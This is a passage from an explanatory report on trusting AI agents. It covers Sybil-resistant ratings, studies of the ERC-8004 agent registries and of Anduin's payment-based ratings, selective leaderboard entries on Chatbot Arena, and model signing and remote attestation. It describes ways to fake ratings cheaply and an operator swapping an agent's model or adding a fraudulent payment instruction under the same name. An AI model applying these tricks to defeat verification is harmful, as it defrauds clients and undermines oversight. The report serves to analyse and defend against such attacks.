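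This proof, like Douceur's argument, assumes that names are free. The copy would cost about 260 dollars at the average American price of a phone code, and 30,000 dollars at 30 dollars per iris scan. The proof also considers the record at only one moment. Registration dates would reveal which half is the copy, but only until the fake accounts have aged.

Attackers often don't need to copy everything. According to *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems* (Stannat, Ileri and colleagues, 2021), even basic attacks with fake accounts can exploit PageRank, the formula Google originally used to rank web pages by the links between them.

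### Measuring from a trusted starting point

Ratings can resist fake accounts if they don't treat all accounts equally. Each relying party can calculate its own ratings, starting from its own account or another it trusts. Copying the marketplace with fake accounts is then useless, because no chain of honest dealings connects the copy to the starting account, and every account in the copy scores zero.

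One way to calculate such a rating is to treat each past dealing as a pipe, with the dollar value of the good work as its capacity. Suppose the small firm has bought 10 dollars' worth of good work from a payroll agent, whose operator has bought 100 dollars' worth from the bookkeeping agent. The bookkeeping agent's rating is the *maximum flow*, meaning the most water that could run to it from the firm. Here it is 10, because all the water has to pass through the first pipe.

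The bookkeeping agent's operator can add a thousand fake accounts and connect them with enormous pipes, but this doesn't widen the pipe between the firm and the payroll agent. The maximum flow between two points in a network equals the capacity of the narrowest set of pipes that separates them. If those pipes represent dealings between honest parties, the attacker can't widen them. Cheng and Friedman worked out conditions under which ratings based on paths and flows resist fake accounts.

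Stannat and colleagues point out that this protection limits each account's rating but not the attacker's total gain. No fake account can score higher than the attacker's original account, but each of a thousand fakes can score just as high. If the firm trusts any account rated 10 with 10 dollars, a thousand fakes with that rating can together take 10,000 dollars.

### How far a recommendation should reach

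In *Sybil-proof Accounting Mechanisms with Transitive Trust*, Seuken and Parkes (2014) studied this problem in networks where members do work for each other, such as sharing files. Nobody else can observe the work, so members have to rely on each other's reports. If Ann has sent files to Ben and tells him that Carl has sent files to her, Ben may decide to send files to Carl. This *transitive trust* is useful in a large network, where most pairs of members have never dealt with each other.

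Under strong transitive trust, Ann's word counts no matter how many people she vouches for. Seuken and Parkes proved that such a system lets Ann get unlimited work in return for a fixed amount of effort. They assume that scores don't depend on names or on accounts with no dealings, and that members can't raise their own scores or lower a rival's by making false reports.

Suppose 1,000 real people have worked for Ann. She reports this truthfully, and Ben does a little work for each of them. Now suppose Ann invents 1,000 people and sends the same report. Ben saw none of the work in either case, so the two reports look the same to him except for the names. If he helps the real people, he must also help the fake ones. Ann has to work for Ben only once to earn his trust, however many people she invents.

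Ben can limit the damage by giving Ann a budget for recommendations. In one of Seuken and Parkes's schemes, each unit of work Ann does for Ben adds a point to the budget, and each unit he does for someone she recommended removes one. When no points are left, her recommendations no longer help anyone. Ann can still gain a little by inventing people, because using up the budget doesn't lower her own score. In another scheme, using it up does lower her score, so she gains nothing by inventing people, but an honest Ann then has a reason not to mention people who really helped her.

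The original 2011 version of this theorem mistakenly treated the attack as requiring no work, although Ann first had to work for Ben. Stannat and colleagues noticed the mistake, and the researchers who had published the theorem agreed. Stannat's group repaired the result by adding the condition that each new fake leaves the scores of the earlier fakes intact. If all of Ann's recommendations have to share a fixed amount of trust, the thousandth fake only takes trust from the other 999. The drawback is that if Ann knows 1,000 good workers, each gets far less trust than they deserve.

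These results apply to work that nobody else can see. On a public blockchain, anyone can check that a payment took place, and the payer no longer has the money. Ratings based on these payments could be more reliable than ratings based on members' reports, but most ratings of AI agents on blockchains so far have not used payment records.

### The ERC-8004 registries

ERC-8004 is a standard for publishing the identities and track records of AI agents on blockchains. It launched on Ethereum on 29 January 2026 and defines three registries.

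The identity registry gives each agent a number and a link to a file describing its services. The reputation registry lets other accounts rate the agent by posting a number with up to two labels, such as "uptime". It blocks ratings from the accounts registered as the agent's owner or operators, but an owner can avoid this by opening another account. The validation registry is meant for independent checks of an agent's work, such as repeating the task or using evidence from secure hardware.

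*Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, by Xihan Xiong and colleagues, covers the first two registries on three blockchains up to 13 May 2026. The researchers found no working deployment of the validation registry on these chains, so the strongest of the three kinds of evidence was missing.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file that lists a service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
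| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Reviewers flagged as coordinated | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents with no ratings left without those reviewers | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median cost of moving a score | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

Few of the 173,473 registered agents seem ready to do any work. The researchers report in their summary that 3% to 15% have a "live" service, but they counted services that the files declare, so the share that works may be lower. The same description of a trading agent appears in 49,187 registrations, almost all of them on BNB Smart Chain.

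Most ratings also lack any sign that the reviewer ever used the agent. On each chain, at least 98.7% of ratings included no reference to a payment or a task. The researchers also found that only 6.2% of reviewers on Base had ever made the kind of payment that agents there commonly use, to any recipient. Some of the others may have used a free service or paid from a different account, but that is unlikely to explain nearly all of them.

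### What it costs to move a score

The reputation registry accepts almost any number, and its labels have no fixed scale. Depending on the label, 100 can mean a perfect score, a response time or 100 dollars of revenue. Reviewers on Ethereum used the same label, "review", for scores out of 5 and scores out of 100, so a 4 could be very good or terrible.

Averaging such numbers would be a poor idea even if every reviewer were honest, because each entry affects the mean in proportion to its size. If entries have no effective limit, one extreme entry can outweigh any number of ordinary ones, so a long and honest track record offers no protection. A median is much more robust, because an attacker has to control about half the entries to move it wherever they like.

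But a formula that is harder to manipulate doesn't help much when agents have few ratings and adding more is cheap. The average rated agent had between two and seven ratings, depending on the chain. Even if the registry capped scores at 100, five or fewer additional top ratings would lift most agents' averages above 90. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings, and an attacker could match that number for about 4 dollars at the median price on Base.

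The study compares the cost of moving a score on Base, 0.27 cents for the median agent, with the value at stake. Among agents with at least one payment that the researchers could trace to them, the median agent had received 70 cents, or 259 times that cost, and the mean was $16.74.

An agent's past earnings don't measure what an attacker would gain by changing its score, and the researchers did not test whether manipulated ratings caused anyone to lose money. Even so, for an agent that has earned 70 cents, less than half a percent more business would repay the 0.27 cents spent on improving its score. The low cost seems a serious weakness even if the gains are much smaller than the study's comparison suggests.

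ERC-8004's designers don't recommend using the plain average of all ratings. According to the study, they warn in the specification that unfiltered ratings are open to Sybil attacks, and they leave scoring and filtering to those who use the data. Anyone who calls the registry's own function for summarizing ratings must list the reviewers to include.

This division of labor fits Cheng and Friedman's theorem because each relying party can choose its own trusted starting point. But a small firm that knows none of the reviewers can't draw up a useful list. The specification leaves the rating of reviewers to other services, which the study found did not yet exist. One project, Helixa, calculated its own scores for agents on Base, but these help only its users.

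The researchers disclosed their findings to the standard's proposers and recommended changes for its next revision. The changes include fixed scales for labels, a median or trimmed mean, a limit on each reviewer's influence, and ratings tied to payments that the registry can verify.

### How reliable the flags are

The figures for coordinated reviewers depend only on where each reviewer's account got its first funds. A new blockchain account needs some cryptocurrency to pay transaction fees, so the researchers looked up which account first supplied it. They flagged reviewers whose funding led back to the same source, directly or through a chain of other accounts.

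This would catch an operator who opens a hundred accounts and funds them all from one wallet. It could also catch strangers who use the same cryptocurrency exchange, because an exchange usually pays many customers' withdrawals from a few shared accounts. The researchers excluded funders that are smart contracts, which are programs running on the blockchain, but exchanges often pay withdrawals from ordinary accounts, which this exclusion would not cover. The paper and its appendices do not mention exchange wallets or estimate how many honest reviewers the method flags by mistake.

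According to the study's appendices, 770 ratings on Base included a reference to a payment. The method flagged 713 of them, or 92.6%, the same share as among ratings without any evidence. The study concludes from this that the references are worthless, since nobody verifies them.

But another appendix matches 669 ratings on Base to real payments, nearly all of them into an escrow account that holds clients' money until an agent finishes the job. The method left only 57 of the 770 ratings unflagged, so it must have flagged at least 612 of the 669. Some of these reviewers may have hired their own agents or copied a reference to someone else's payment, but others may have been real customers, and shared funding isn't enough to tell them apart.

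The method can also miss coordinated accounts. One operator on Base funded 80 accounts through a smart contract, so the main count excludes them. Each account gave ten agents a score of 100, and 79 of the accounts never made another transaction.

The evidence of coordination is strongest on BNB Smart Chain, where 20 reviewers with a common funder wrote 21,863 ratings of 312 agents, an average of more than 1,000 each. These make up about three quarters of all ratings on the chain, and 73% of them are scores of exactly 70. Ordinary exchange customers could not plausibly explain this pattern. On Base, the study's examples of such behavior cover a much smaller share of the ratings, and the 90.6% figure is best read as the share of reviewers with linked funding rather than the share who are fake.

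Coordination does not always mean that somebody is inflating scores. Among agents with both flagged and other ratings, removing the flagged ones lowered the median agent's score by 11 points on Ethereum, raised it by 9 on BNB Smart Chain, and barely changed it on Base. Some of the accounts behind the flagged ratings may belong to automated testing services, or to people hoping to earn a reward for activity on a new platform.

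The study recommends limiting the combined influence of reviewers with the same funder. This would make fake reviews more expensive, but the registry would first have to identify which funders are exchanges. Otherwise thousands of an exchange's customers would have to share one vote, while an attacker could escape the limit by funding each account from a different source.

### Turning payments into ratings

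*Anduin* (Ramji, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) proposes ignoring reviews and using only payments. The system needs no new identity checks or deposits because the payment records already exist.

The records come from x402, a way for software to pay for online services. When an agent requests something, the server replies with a price and the web status code 402, which means "payment required". The agent repeats the request with a signed authorization, and a third party submits the payment to a blockchain. Most payments use USDC, a digital token meant to be worth one dollar.

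Ramji and colleagues collected about 66 million x402 payments from 23 March to 26 August 2026. The payments totaled $6.1 million, with a median of one cent, and went from 162,882 buyers to 50,390 providers. Buyers and providers are counted by account, so nobody knows how many separate people or companies they represent.

Anduin rates providers separately for each buyer. It starts with the providers the buyer already pays, finds their other customers, and checks which other providers these fellow customers pay. Every route from the buyer to a new provider therefore consists of three payments, one from the buyer to a known provider, one from a fellow customer to that same provider, and one from that fellow customer to the new provider.

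In one of the study's examples, Ramji and colleagues compare three ways to rate a new provider. A buyer has paid a known provider 4 dollars. One co-user has paid the known provider and the new one 8 dollars each, and a second co-user has paid them 1 dollar each.

The plain flow rating is 4, because all the flow has to pass through the buyer's payment of 4 dollars. The second method, a summed flow, calculates the flow through each co-user separately and adds the results. The first co-user can carry 4, since the buyer's payment is still the limit, and the second co-user can carry 1, so the rating is 5. The third method, an amplified flow, multiplies the buyer's payment by the number of co-users who have paid both providers. Two co-users turn the 4 into 8, and the first co-user's payments are large enough to carry all 8, so the rating is 8.

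The two looser methods exist because plain flow often can't rank providers. The flow never exceeds what the buyer has spent, so many providers reach the same maximum. In the study's test, this produced ties for 78% of the buyers.

### Why a fake rating costs real money

Suppose an attacker sets up a new provider and any number of fake buyers. To create a route from a real buyer to the new provider, a fake buyer has to pay a provider that the real buyer already uses. That provider is an outsider, so the attacker doesn't get the money back. Payments from the fake buyers to the attacker's own provider cost only transaction fees, but the flow through them is limited by the payments to outsiders.

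If the attacker pays outsiders m dollars in total, the fake rating satisfies

rating ≤ m

for all three methods. To beat the rating of 8 in the example, the attacker has to pay the known provider more than 8 dollars. Dividing this among a thousand fake buyers doesn't raise the rating any further, and it adds a fee for every extra payment.

The proof depends on two assumptions. One is that no honest co-user has paid the attacker's provider, because Ramji and colleagues treat any such payment as a sign of genuine service. But a customer who pays for something useless or undelivered leaves the same record as a satisfied one, so a fraudulent provider can improve its rating by defrauding people.

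The other assumption is that the attacker doesn't control any provider the buyer already uses. An attacker who does can have fake buyers pay that provider, losing only the fees, and then promote a second provider under a new name. Plain flow would still limit the new provider's rating to what the buyer has spent. The summed and amplified ratings would keep growing with each fake buyer, much as in Stannat and colleagues' example of a thousand equally trusted fakes. An established provider that expects to lose its reputation could use this method to prepare a replacement.

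### Accuracy and the cost of an attack

To test the ratings, Ramji and colleagues used the 90 days of payments up to 21 June and checked which new provider each buyer paid first in the following 30 days. They could do this for only 813 of 136,646 buyers. Most of the others made no payments in those 30 days, and some paid only providers they had used before or providers with too few customers to be included. The 813 buyers had an average of 381 providers to choose from, so a random guess would be right about 0.3% of the time.

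They then calculated how much an attacker would have to spend to rank a new provider first, or in the top 25, on all 813 buyers' lists. The table compares their three methods with simpler ones.

| Rating based on | Next provider ranked first | Cost of first place | Cost of a top-25 place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of buyers | 3.7% | $217,539 | $310 |
| Amount spent by co-users | 12.1% | $0.02 | $0.02 |
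| Number of co-users | 23.2% | $358 | $50 |
| Plain flow | 4.8% | $4,673 | $898 |
| Summed flow | 20.0% | $4,330 | $494 |
| Amplified flow | 22.8% | $8,259 | $554 |

Amplified flow is about as accurate as counting co-users, which online shops have long done to recommend products. But faking first place costs 23 times as much with amplified flow. Faking a place in the top 25, which may be enough if agents compare several providers, costs 11 times as much.

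The study's two headline numbers describe different versions of the rating. The 23.6% accuracy comes from a version that gives large payments less weight, while the $8,259 cost comes from a version with a slightly lower accuracy of 22.8%.

The 8,259 dollars equal 20% of what the 813 buyers had spent in 90 days, or about 10 dollars per buyer. An attacker can also target a single buyer. The largest had spent 12,612 dollars, and an attacker could take first place on that buyer's list for 291 dollars. Counting co-users would have cut this cost to 1.86 dollars, but even 291 dollars is a small obstacle if the buyer is likely to spend thousands. The real cost is lower still if the attacker has a use for the services it buys from the outside providers.

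### What payments leave out

A buyer that has made no payments has no known providers, so it gets no ratings. Ramji and colleagues suggest that such buyers start with a list of approved providers, which brings back the trusted authority the system was meant to avoid. A new provider also has no rating until a co-user pays it. This is a form of the dues Friedman and Resnick described, since an honest newcomer must find its first customers without a rating.

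Shared accounts also distort ratings. If a company pays for everything from one wallet, the records mix its bookkeeping agent's purchases with its travel-booking agent's, and the resulting ratings don't accurately describe either one.

The test also measures only whether a rating predicts the next purchase, not whether the purchase turned out well. In just over half of the buyer-provider pairs, the buyer paid only once. Some of those buyers may have needed the service only once, and others may have been disappointed.

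Repeat business is probably better evidence of quality. When the researchers counted the days on which a buyer had paid a provider, amplified flow ranked the right provider first for 25.5% of buyers, the best result in the study. They didn't calculate an attack cost for this version because they couldn't express waiting time in dollars. As with waiting periods for new names, an attacker can put a thousand fake buyers through the wait at the same time.

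All of the authors worked at Circle, which issues USDC, when they did this work, and one has since left. Circle benefits if payment records in its currency become valuable. The authors also designed both the ratings and the attacks on them. The mathematical bound doesn't depend on who proved it, but other researchers might find cheaper attacks that break its assumptions.

### Rating the bookkeeping agent

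Suppose the operator of the bookkeeping agent has stolen from one client and returns under a new name. The small firm has spent 300 dollars on other agents in the past 90 days and chooses its bookkeeper by plain flow. No provider can score more than 300 on the firm's list, so the operator can reach the maximum by paying 300 dollars to providers the firm already uses. If the firm then gives the operator access to its bank account, the operator can steal 5,000 dollars.

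The rating fails here because the cost of faking it depends on what the firm spends on agents, while the amount the operator can steal depends on what the firm entrusts to them. The firm could fix this by never entrusting an agent with more than its rating. According to Ramji and colleagues, an earlier system for online markets, called Bazaar, used maximum flow in this way, treating a purchase as safe only if the flow between buyer and seller exceeded the price. With a limit of 300 dollars, the operator would have to spend at least as much on the fake rating as it could steal from the firm.

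This works for one client but not necessarily for forty. If all forty use the same popular provider, the operator's payments to that provider count toward its rating with each of them. The operator could spend 300 dollars once and then steal 300 from every client, 12,000 in total. To prevent this, the clients would have to treat the rating as a shared budget, like the one Ben keeps for Ann's recommendations, and reduce it whenever one of them relies on it. They would then need to tell each other how much they had entrusted to the agent, and an attacker's fake clients could use up an honest agent's budget by claiming to have hired it.

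## Good records selected from many attempts

Honest ratings can still mislead if an operator runs an agent under many names and shows clients only the luckiest one. How badly they mislead depends on how many names the operator tried.

### Ten successes from a coin-flip agent

Suppose an agent has a 50% chance of getting each job right, and its operator wants a name with ten successes and no failures. Each name has a 1 in 1,024 chance, so the operator needs 1,024 names on average. If the operator drops each name at its first failure, the agent does a first job under every name, a second under about half of them, a third under about a quarter, and so on up to the tenth. That averages just under two jobs per name, or 2,046 jobs in total.

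The table shows the average cost of such a record. The fees include the price of an American phone code and what buyers in China paid for an iris scan.

| Entry fee per name | Each job costs $0.01 | Each job costs $1 | Each job costs $10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $20 | $2,046 | $20,460 |
| $0.26 | $287 | $2,312 | $20,726 |
| $30 | $30,740 | $32,766 | $51,180 |
| $1,000 | $1,024,020 | $1,026,046 | $1,044,460 |

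The cost of a job here is what the operator spends on it minus what the client pays, so it can be negative if clients also pay for bad work. The operator can also use the names in parallel, so the whole search may take no longer than ten jobs.

A good agent earns the same record much more cheaply. If it succeeds 95% of the time, it has a 60% chance of completing ten jobs without a failure on its first attempt, and its operator needs an average of 1.7 names and 13 jobs to get a perfect record. At 30 dollars per name and a dollar per job, that costs 64 dollars, compared with 32,766 for the coin-flip agent. A uniform fee can therefore separate good operators from bad ones, as Spence's condition requires, if clients also insist on a perfect record. It hardly separates good operators from mediocre ones, because an agent that succeeds 90% of the time can get the same record for about 105 dollars.

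### How much to believe a perfect ten

In a hypothetical market of 100,000 sellers, 1% have an agent that succeeds 95% of the time, and the rest have agents that succeed half the time. If each seller runs its agent once on ten tasks, about 599 of the good agents and 97 of the others succeed at all ten. A client who sees a perfect record can then be 86% confident that the agent is good.

Now suppose every seller tries 1,000 names and shows only the best record. All 1,000 good sellers will have a perfect ten, but so will about 61,700 of the others, because a coin-flip agent has a 62% chance of at least one perfect ten in 1,000 tries. The client's confidence falls to 1.6%, barely above the 1% it would have been without any record. It would be 51% with ten tries per seller and 10% with a hundred. A seller who succeeded on the first try can't prove it, and gets no more credit than the rest.

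Asking for a longer record helps if bad agents fail often. Twenty flawless jobs then bring confidence back to 91%, even if everyone can try 1,000 names. But if bad agents succeed 90% of the time, almost every seller can find a record of twenty flawless jobs among 1,000 names.

### Private tests on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, ranks language models by popular vote. Users enter a prompt, read answers from two anonymous models and choose the better one. The site turns these "battles" into scores that account for the strength of each model's opponents.

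Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, examined 2 million battles and 243 models from 42 providers, covering January 2024 to April 2025. They also collected about 5,800 battles themselves to find unannounced models. They counted 27 private variants from Meta shortly before it released Llama 4, and ten from Google. According to the paper's conference abstract, the provider with 27 variants then made one model public, which ranked second. The site published scores only for publicly available models, so visitors couldn't see how the other variants had scored.

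The ranked model also wasn't the one people could download. In a statement Willison (2025) quoted, the site's operator said Meta should have made it clearer that its entry was customized to appeal to human voters, and promised to add the downloadable version.

Singh and colleagues measured the benefit of multiple entries by entering the same model twice under different names. The two entries scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine other models between them.

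LMArena objected in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the first gap was within the expected statistical noise. That is true, since the margins of error were about 20 points, but a developer exploits this noise by hiding the lower of two scores.

The two sides also disagree about how much a developer can gain. Singh and colleagues simulated the effect but report the result inconsistently, as about 100 points for ten variants in one place and about 50 points for twenty in another. LMArena replied that these numbers depended on an arbitrarily chosen spread between variants. It estimated the bias at around 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and said the bias shrinks to zero as new votes come in.

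A rough check supports the lower figure. The best of 27 identical variants should score about two standard errors above their true level. If a margin of 20 points is a 95% interval, the standard error is about 10, so luck would add about 20 points, or fewer with more votes. Any larger gain must come from real differences between variants. LMArena thinks it is good that the site helps developers find their best model, which is reasonable as long as they then release that model.

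Developers also collect data through private variants. Singh and colleagues found that going from one variant to three raised the share of Arena prompts they collected from 5.9% to 19.4%. Training on Arena data raised a model's win rate on a related test, ArenaHard, from 23.5% to 49.9%. LMArena pointed out that ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 questions with an AI judge, so the gain may not carry over to human voters.

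Both sides have a stake in the dispute. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, whose models compete on the site. The operator has since built a paid evaluation service with $100 million in annualized revenue, according to a June report by Constantin (2026), *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*.

LMArena denied favoring anyone. It said that its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could test as many variants as capacity allowed. It nevertheless proposed to mark a score as "provisional" until 2,000 new votes had come in after release, if the developer had tested more than ten variants in parallel. The rule it adopted, dated 18 September 2025 in Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, is broader in one respect, since any model first tested anonymously now carries a "preliminary" tag until it has enough fresh votes.

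The tag addresses luck only partly if the score still includes the old votes. If 3,000 old votes produced a bias of 11 points, adding 2,000 unbiased votes would reduce it only to about 6.6. The tag also doesn't show visitors how many variants the developer tried.

A leaderboard can overrate its leader even if every developer enters one model and hides nothing, because the model at the top is more likely to have been lucky. In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) estimated that the top score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of 500 programming tasks, was about 0.9 points too high for this reason. Two of the 173 models were tied at that score, 79.2%. The top score rose 13 times in 2025, and seven of those increases were smaller than 0.9 points.

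### Mutual funds with a private past

Investment companies have long selected records in the same way. In *incubation*, a company starts several small mutual funds with its own money and runs them until they have a track record. It then opens some to the public and closes the others.

*Mutual Fund Incubation* (Evans, 2010) found that funds in incubation outperformed other funds by 3.5%, adjusted for risk, and attracted more money when they opened, but their performance advantage then disappeared. A working paper, *Does Alpha Really Matter?* (Evans, 2009), compared the funds that companies opened with those they closed. The opened funds had total returns over 13% a year higher, but the difference was not significant after adjusting for risk. The companies seem to have selected funds by total return, the number that customers look at.

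The practice was common. Gibson and Finke (2014), in *Investor preference for skewness and the incubation of mutual funds*, classified 23% of 1,698 American stock funds as incubated because they received a ticker symbol at least a year after they started. These funds roughly quadrupled in size soon after opening, while their average returns fell. However, Shirley and Stark (2016), in *Why Do Fund Families Release Underperforming Incubated Mutual Funds?*, found that companies also opened many funds that had done badly in incubation, so selection for good records can't fully explain which funds they opened.

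Gibson and Finke also argue that incubation rewards companies for choosing investments with a small chance of very high returns, because they can hide the failures. Operators of AI agents have a similar incentive to choose agents whose successes come in streaks. The figure of 1,024 names assumes that each job is a separate coin flip. If an agent instead gets all ten jobs right or all ten wrong, with equal probability, its average success rate is the same but its operator needs only two names.

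### What each remedy needs

Registering every attempt before it begins helps, but American fund rules show why it isn't enough on its own. According to *Star Creation*, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) doesn't let companies advertise a fund's performance from before it registered. But a company can register all its candidate funds at the start, wait, and advertise only the winners without telling investors how it chose them. Evans could study the closed funds because SEC filings preserved their histories, but few investors would have looked up those filings.

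Registration therefore works only if the registry displays abandoned attempts next to the successful one and clients ignore unregistered results. Singh and colleagues recommended something close to this for Arena, which would permanently publish every score and set a public limit of, say, three variants at a time. The limit alone would be weak, because a developer could test three more variants the following week.

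A registry doesn't have to cover private rehearsals if the registered attempt uses new tasks. If an operator tries 1,000 agents privately and registers the luckiest, its luck in rehearsal won't carry over to the official result. But if the official tasks are public, as on many benchmarks, the operator can rehearse on the test itself.

Publishing only the number of attempts reveals less than it seems to. Besides an honest count, clients need to know how similar the attempts were. Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, calculated that 27 related variants can inflate the best result as much as anywhere from 5 to 19 independent ones, depending on how closely their scores move together. In the extreme case, identical models that give identical answers to a fixed test gain nothing from being entered repeatedly. (On Arena they do gain, because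 each copy meets different voters.)

A claim based on weak evidence may remain unsupported even after an exact correction for hidden attempts. Yang and Chen checked 394 pairs of adjacent models on another ranking, the Open LLM Leaderboard, and found that in 391 pairs the higher model's lead lacked statistical support even before they allowed for any hidden attempts.

A registry could also combine the records of all of a principal's names. The coin-flip operator's combined record would show, on average, 1,023 failures in 2,046 jobs, so clients could see that the agent fails about half the time. This requires a reliable link from each name to its principal, and it fails if the operator pays other people to register. It can also be unfair to a developer who has replaced a bad agent with a much better one, unless clients can see which results belong to which agent.

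Clients who can't trust any registry can set their own tests. A client who is 1.6% confident in an agent after seeing it pass ten jobs out of ten would be 29% confident if the agent then passed five new jobs, and 91% if it passed ten. The client has to choose the new jobs after the seller has chosen the agent, keep them secret, and make sure the same agent does the real work.

Across 14 benchmarks, Xu and colleagues repeatedly ranked models on one half of the tasks and scored them again on the other. The leader's first score differed from its second by an average of 2.38 percentage points. In *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) similarly choose among prompts using one set of questions and measure performance on another.

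However, fresh tests can also introduce selection. An agent with a 50% chance of passing each job will pass ten new jobs once in 1,024 tries on average, and if rejection carries no penalty, its operator can keep applying to other clients. Good agents soon find work and stop applying, so a growing share of the applicants will be bad.

Charging a fee for each attempt can make this kind of selection unprofitable. Suppose that the small firm gives any agent with ten successes in ten jobs access to its bank account, and that the operator of a coin-flip agent wants to steal the 5,000 dollars. At a dollar per job, the operator spends 2,046 dollars on jobs on average, so a fee of 3 dollars per name would make the plan unprofitable. The fee must be nonrefundable and apply to abandoned attempts too.

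This fee is much lower than the 1,000 dollars the bookkeeping agent's operator had to pay, because the coin-flip operator pays it about 1,024 times. It would hardly deter a thief with a competent agent, who needs only one or two names. It would also do little to stop large companies from selecting their best results. Even at 1,000 dollars per variant, Meta's 27 private tests would have cost it only 27,000 dollars.

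## Proving which model and configuration is running

A good record is weak evidence of how an agent works today if its operator has since changed the configuration running under the same name. The bookkeeping agent's operator could complete 200 jobs with an expensive model, then switch to a cheap one or add an instruction to pay 5,000 dollars to a new supplier.

Hu and colleagues call such a swap "config-swap laundering". To detect it, the small firm has to know which configuration did the earlier jobs and whether the same one is running now.

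### Signing the files

The first step is to give the configuration a fingerprint, using a hash function like those in proof of work. SHA-256, a widely used one, reduces even a model of several hundred gigabytes to 256 bits, and changing a single weight changes about half of them. Finding a different model with the same hash would take about 2²⁵⁶ attempts, which is impossible in practice.

The developer signs the model's hash with a private key that only they hold, because an attacker who can replace a model on a download site can usually replace the published hash too. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key.

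The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) maintains a standard way to sign AI models. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) announced the first full version in April 2025. The software hashes every file in a model's folder, and the developer signs the list of hashes. A user who downloads the folder hashes the files again, compares the results with the list and checks the signature. The check fails if anyone has altered a file since the developer signed the list.

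The standard works with any file format and size, so an operator could put an agent's instructions and control code in the same folder. OpenSSF also lets developers choose what kind of key to use. A self-signed certificate shows only that whoever holds the key signed the files, and a thief can make one as easily as anyone else. Sigstore, a free signing service, instead ties the signature to an account such as a company email address. The example commands in Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* require the user to state whose signature they expect and which login provider should have confirmed it.

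Large companies support the standard. OpenSSF credits contributors from Google, NVIDIA, Meta, Microsoft, IBM and Intel, among others. HiddenLayer, a security company that helped develop the standard, reported that NVIDIA's model catalog was adopting it. In September 2025, an industry group approved the Coalition for Secure AI's *Signing ML Artifacts*, a paper on building such signatures into tamper-proof records. None of this shows how many users check the signatures.

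According to Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025), a successful signature check confirms that the model is exactly what its creators intended, though their intentions may have been bad. More importantly, the signature covers only files on a disk, so an operator can download a signed model, show clients the valid signature and answer their requests with something else. Sharif makes this point in a draft for an internet standard and adds that no production system signs each answer in a way that ties it to a particular model version.

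### Reports from a secure processor

Remote attestation can link the answers to the files that produced them. It relies on processors that can run a program in an *enclave*, an encrypted area that even the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read or alter. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes how a client checks such an enclave.

When the enclave starts, the hardware hashes the firmware and software it loads, producing hashes called measurements. The enclave then creates a key pair and never releases the private key. The chip puts the measurements and the enclave's public key into a report and signs it with a secret key that nobody should be able to extract from the chip. The client checks the signature with the manufacturer's public key and compares the measurements with those of software that it, or someone it trusts, has inspected. If both checks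 pass, the client encrypts its request with the enclave's public key.

The last step ensures that only the enclave described in the report can read the request. Otherwise, an operator could show a genuine report from one machine and answer from another.

The measurements don't automatically cover the model, because weights are usually too large to be part of the software that the enclave loads at the start. The measured software has to hash the weights, instructions and memory files when they arrive and add the results to a signed report. Tools that run on other computers remain outside the enclave.

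Apple's Private Cloud Compute, which handles AI requests too demanding for a phone, already uses remote attestation. A phone sends its request only to servers that can attest to running software Apple has published for inspection. Apple designed the system mainly to protect users' privacy, but the check also verifies which software will process the request.

Schnabl and colleagues propose using enclaves for safety tests when the developer won't reveal the weights and the auditor won't reveal the questions. Both sides encrypt their files and send them to an enclave, which runs the test and publishes a signed report in a public log. The report links the result to the hashes of the model, the test code and the questions. Later, a second enclave serves the model to users. It compares the hash of the loaded model with the one in the log and stops if they differ. Each answer comes with a signed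 statement linking it to the prompt, the model and the test result.

The researchers built a prototype with Llama 3.1 8B, a fairly small model, on Amazon's enclaves. These enclaves had no graphics processor (GPU) and little memory, so they *quantized* the model, storing its weights with fewer digits. It produced 1.84 tokens (word fragments) per second and cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens. The unquantized model on an ordinary GPU produced 202 tokens per second and cost $0.12 per 100,000 tokens, about 1/48 as much.

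Most of that difference comes from the missing GPU. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, ran a similar model on an NVIDIA H100, a GPU that supports remote attestation. With 64 simultaneous requests, the protected version processed 943 tokens per second and the unprotected one 971, a loss of less than 3%. With one request at a time, the loss was about 15%. Remote attestation therefore slows a busy service only slightly if its model fits on one such GPU. Schnabl and colleagues noted that their enclave technology did not extend across several GPUs, which could still limit larger models.

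Their design also lets a developer test a quantized model and deploy the full model, with an attestation that the quantized model was derived from the full one. This is risky because the two can behave differently. On a general-knowledge test, the quantized model in the enclave answered 51.4% of questions correctly, while the full model on the GPU answered 58.9% correctly.

Researchers have broken some of these hardware guarantees at modest cost. Each report includes the software version, so clients can reject versions with known faults, but they still have to trust the manufacturer. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same test on chips from several manufacturers, so that clients can choose which manufacturer to trust. But one compromised chip would then be enough to leak the weights and the secret questions.

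### Proving a calculation

Zero-knowledge proofs, which let people use a personhood credential without showing which one they hold, could also replace trust in a chip with mathematics. The operator first publishes h, a hash of the model's weights. For a request x and an answer y, the operator then proves the statement

"I know weights W such that H(W) = h and f(W, x) = y"

where H is the hash function and f is the calculation that turns weights and a request into an answer. The weights themselves stay secret.

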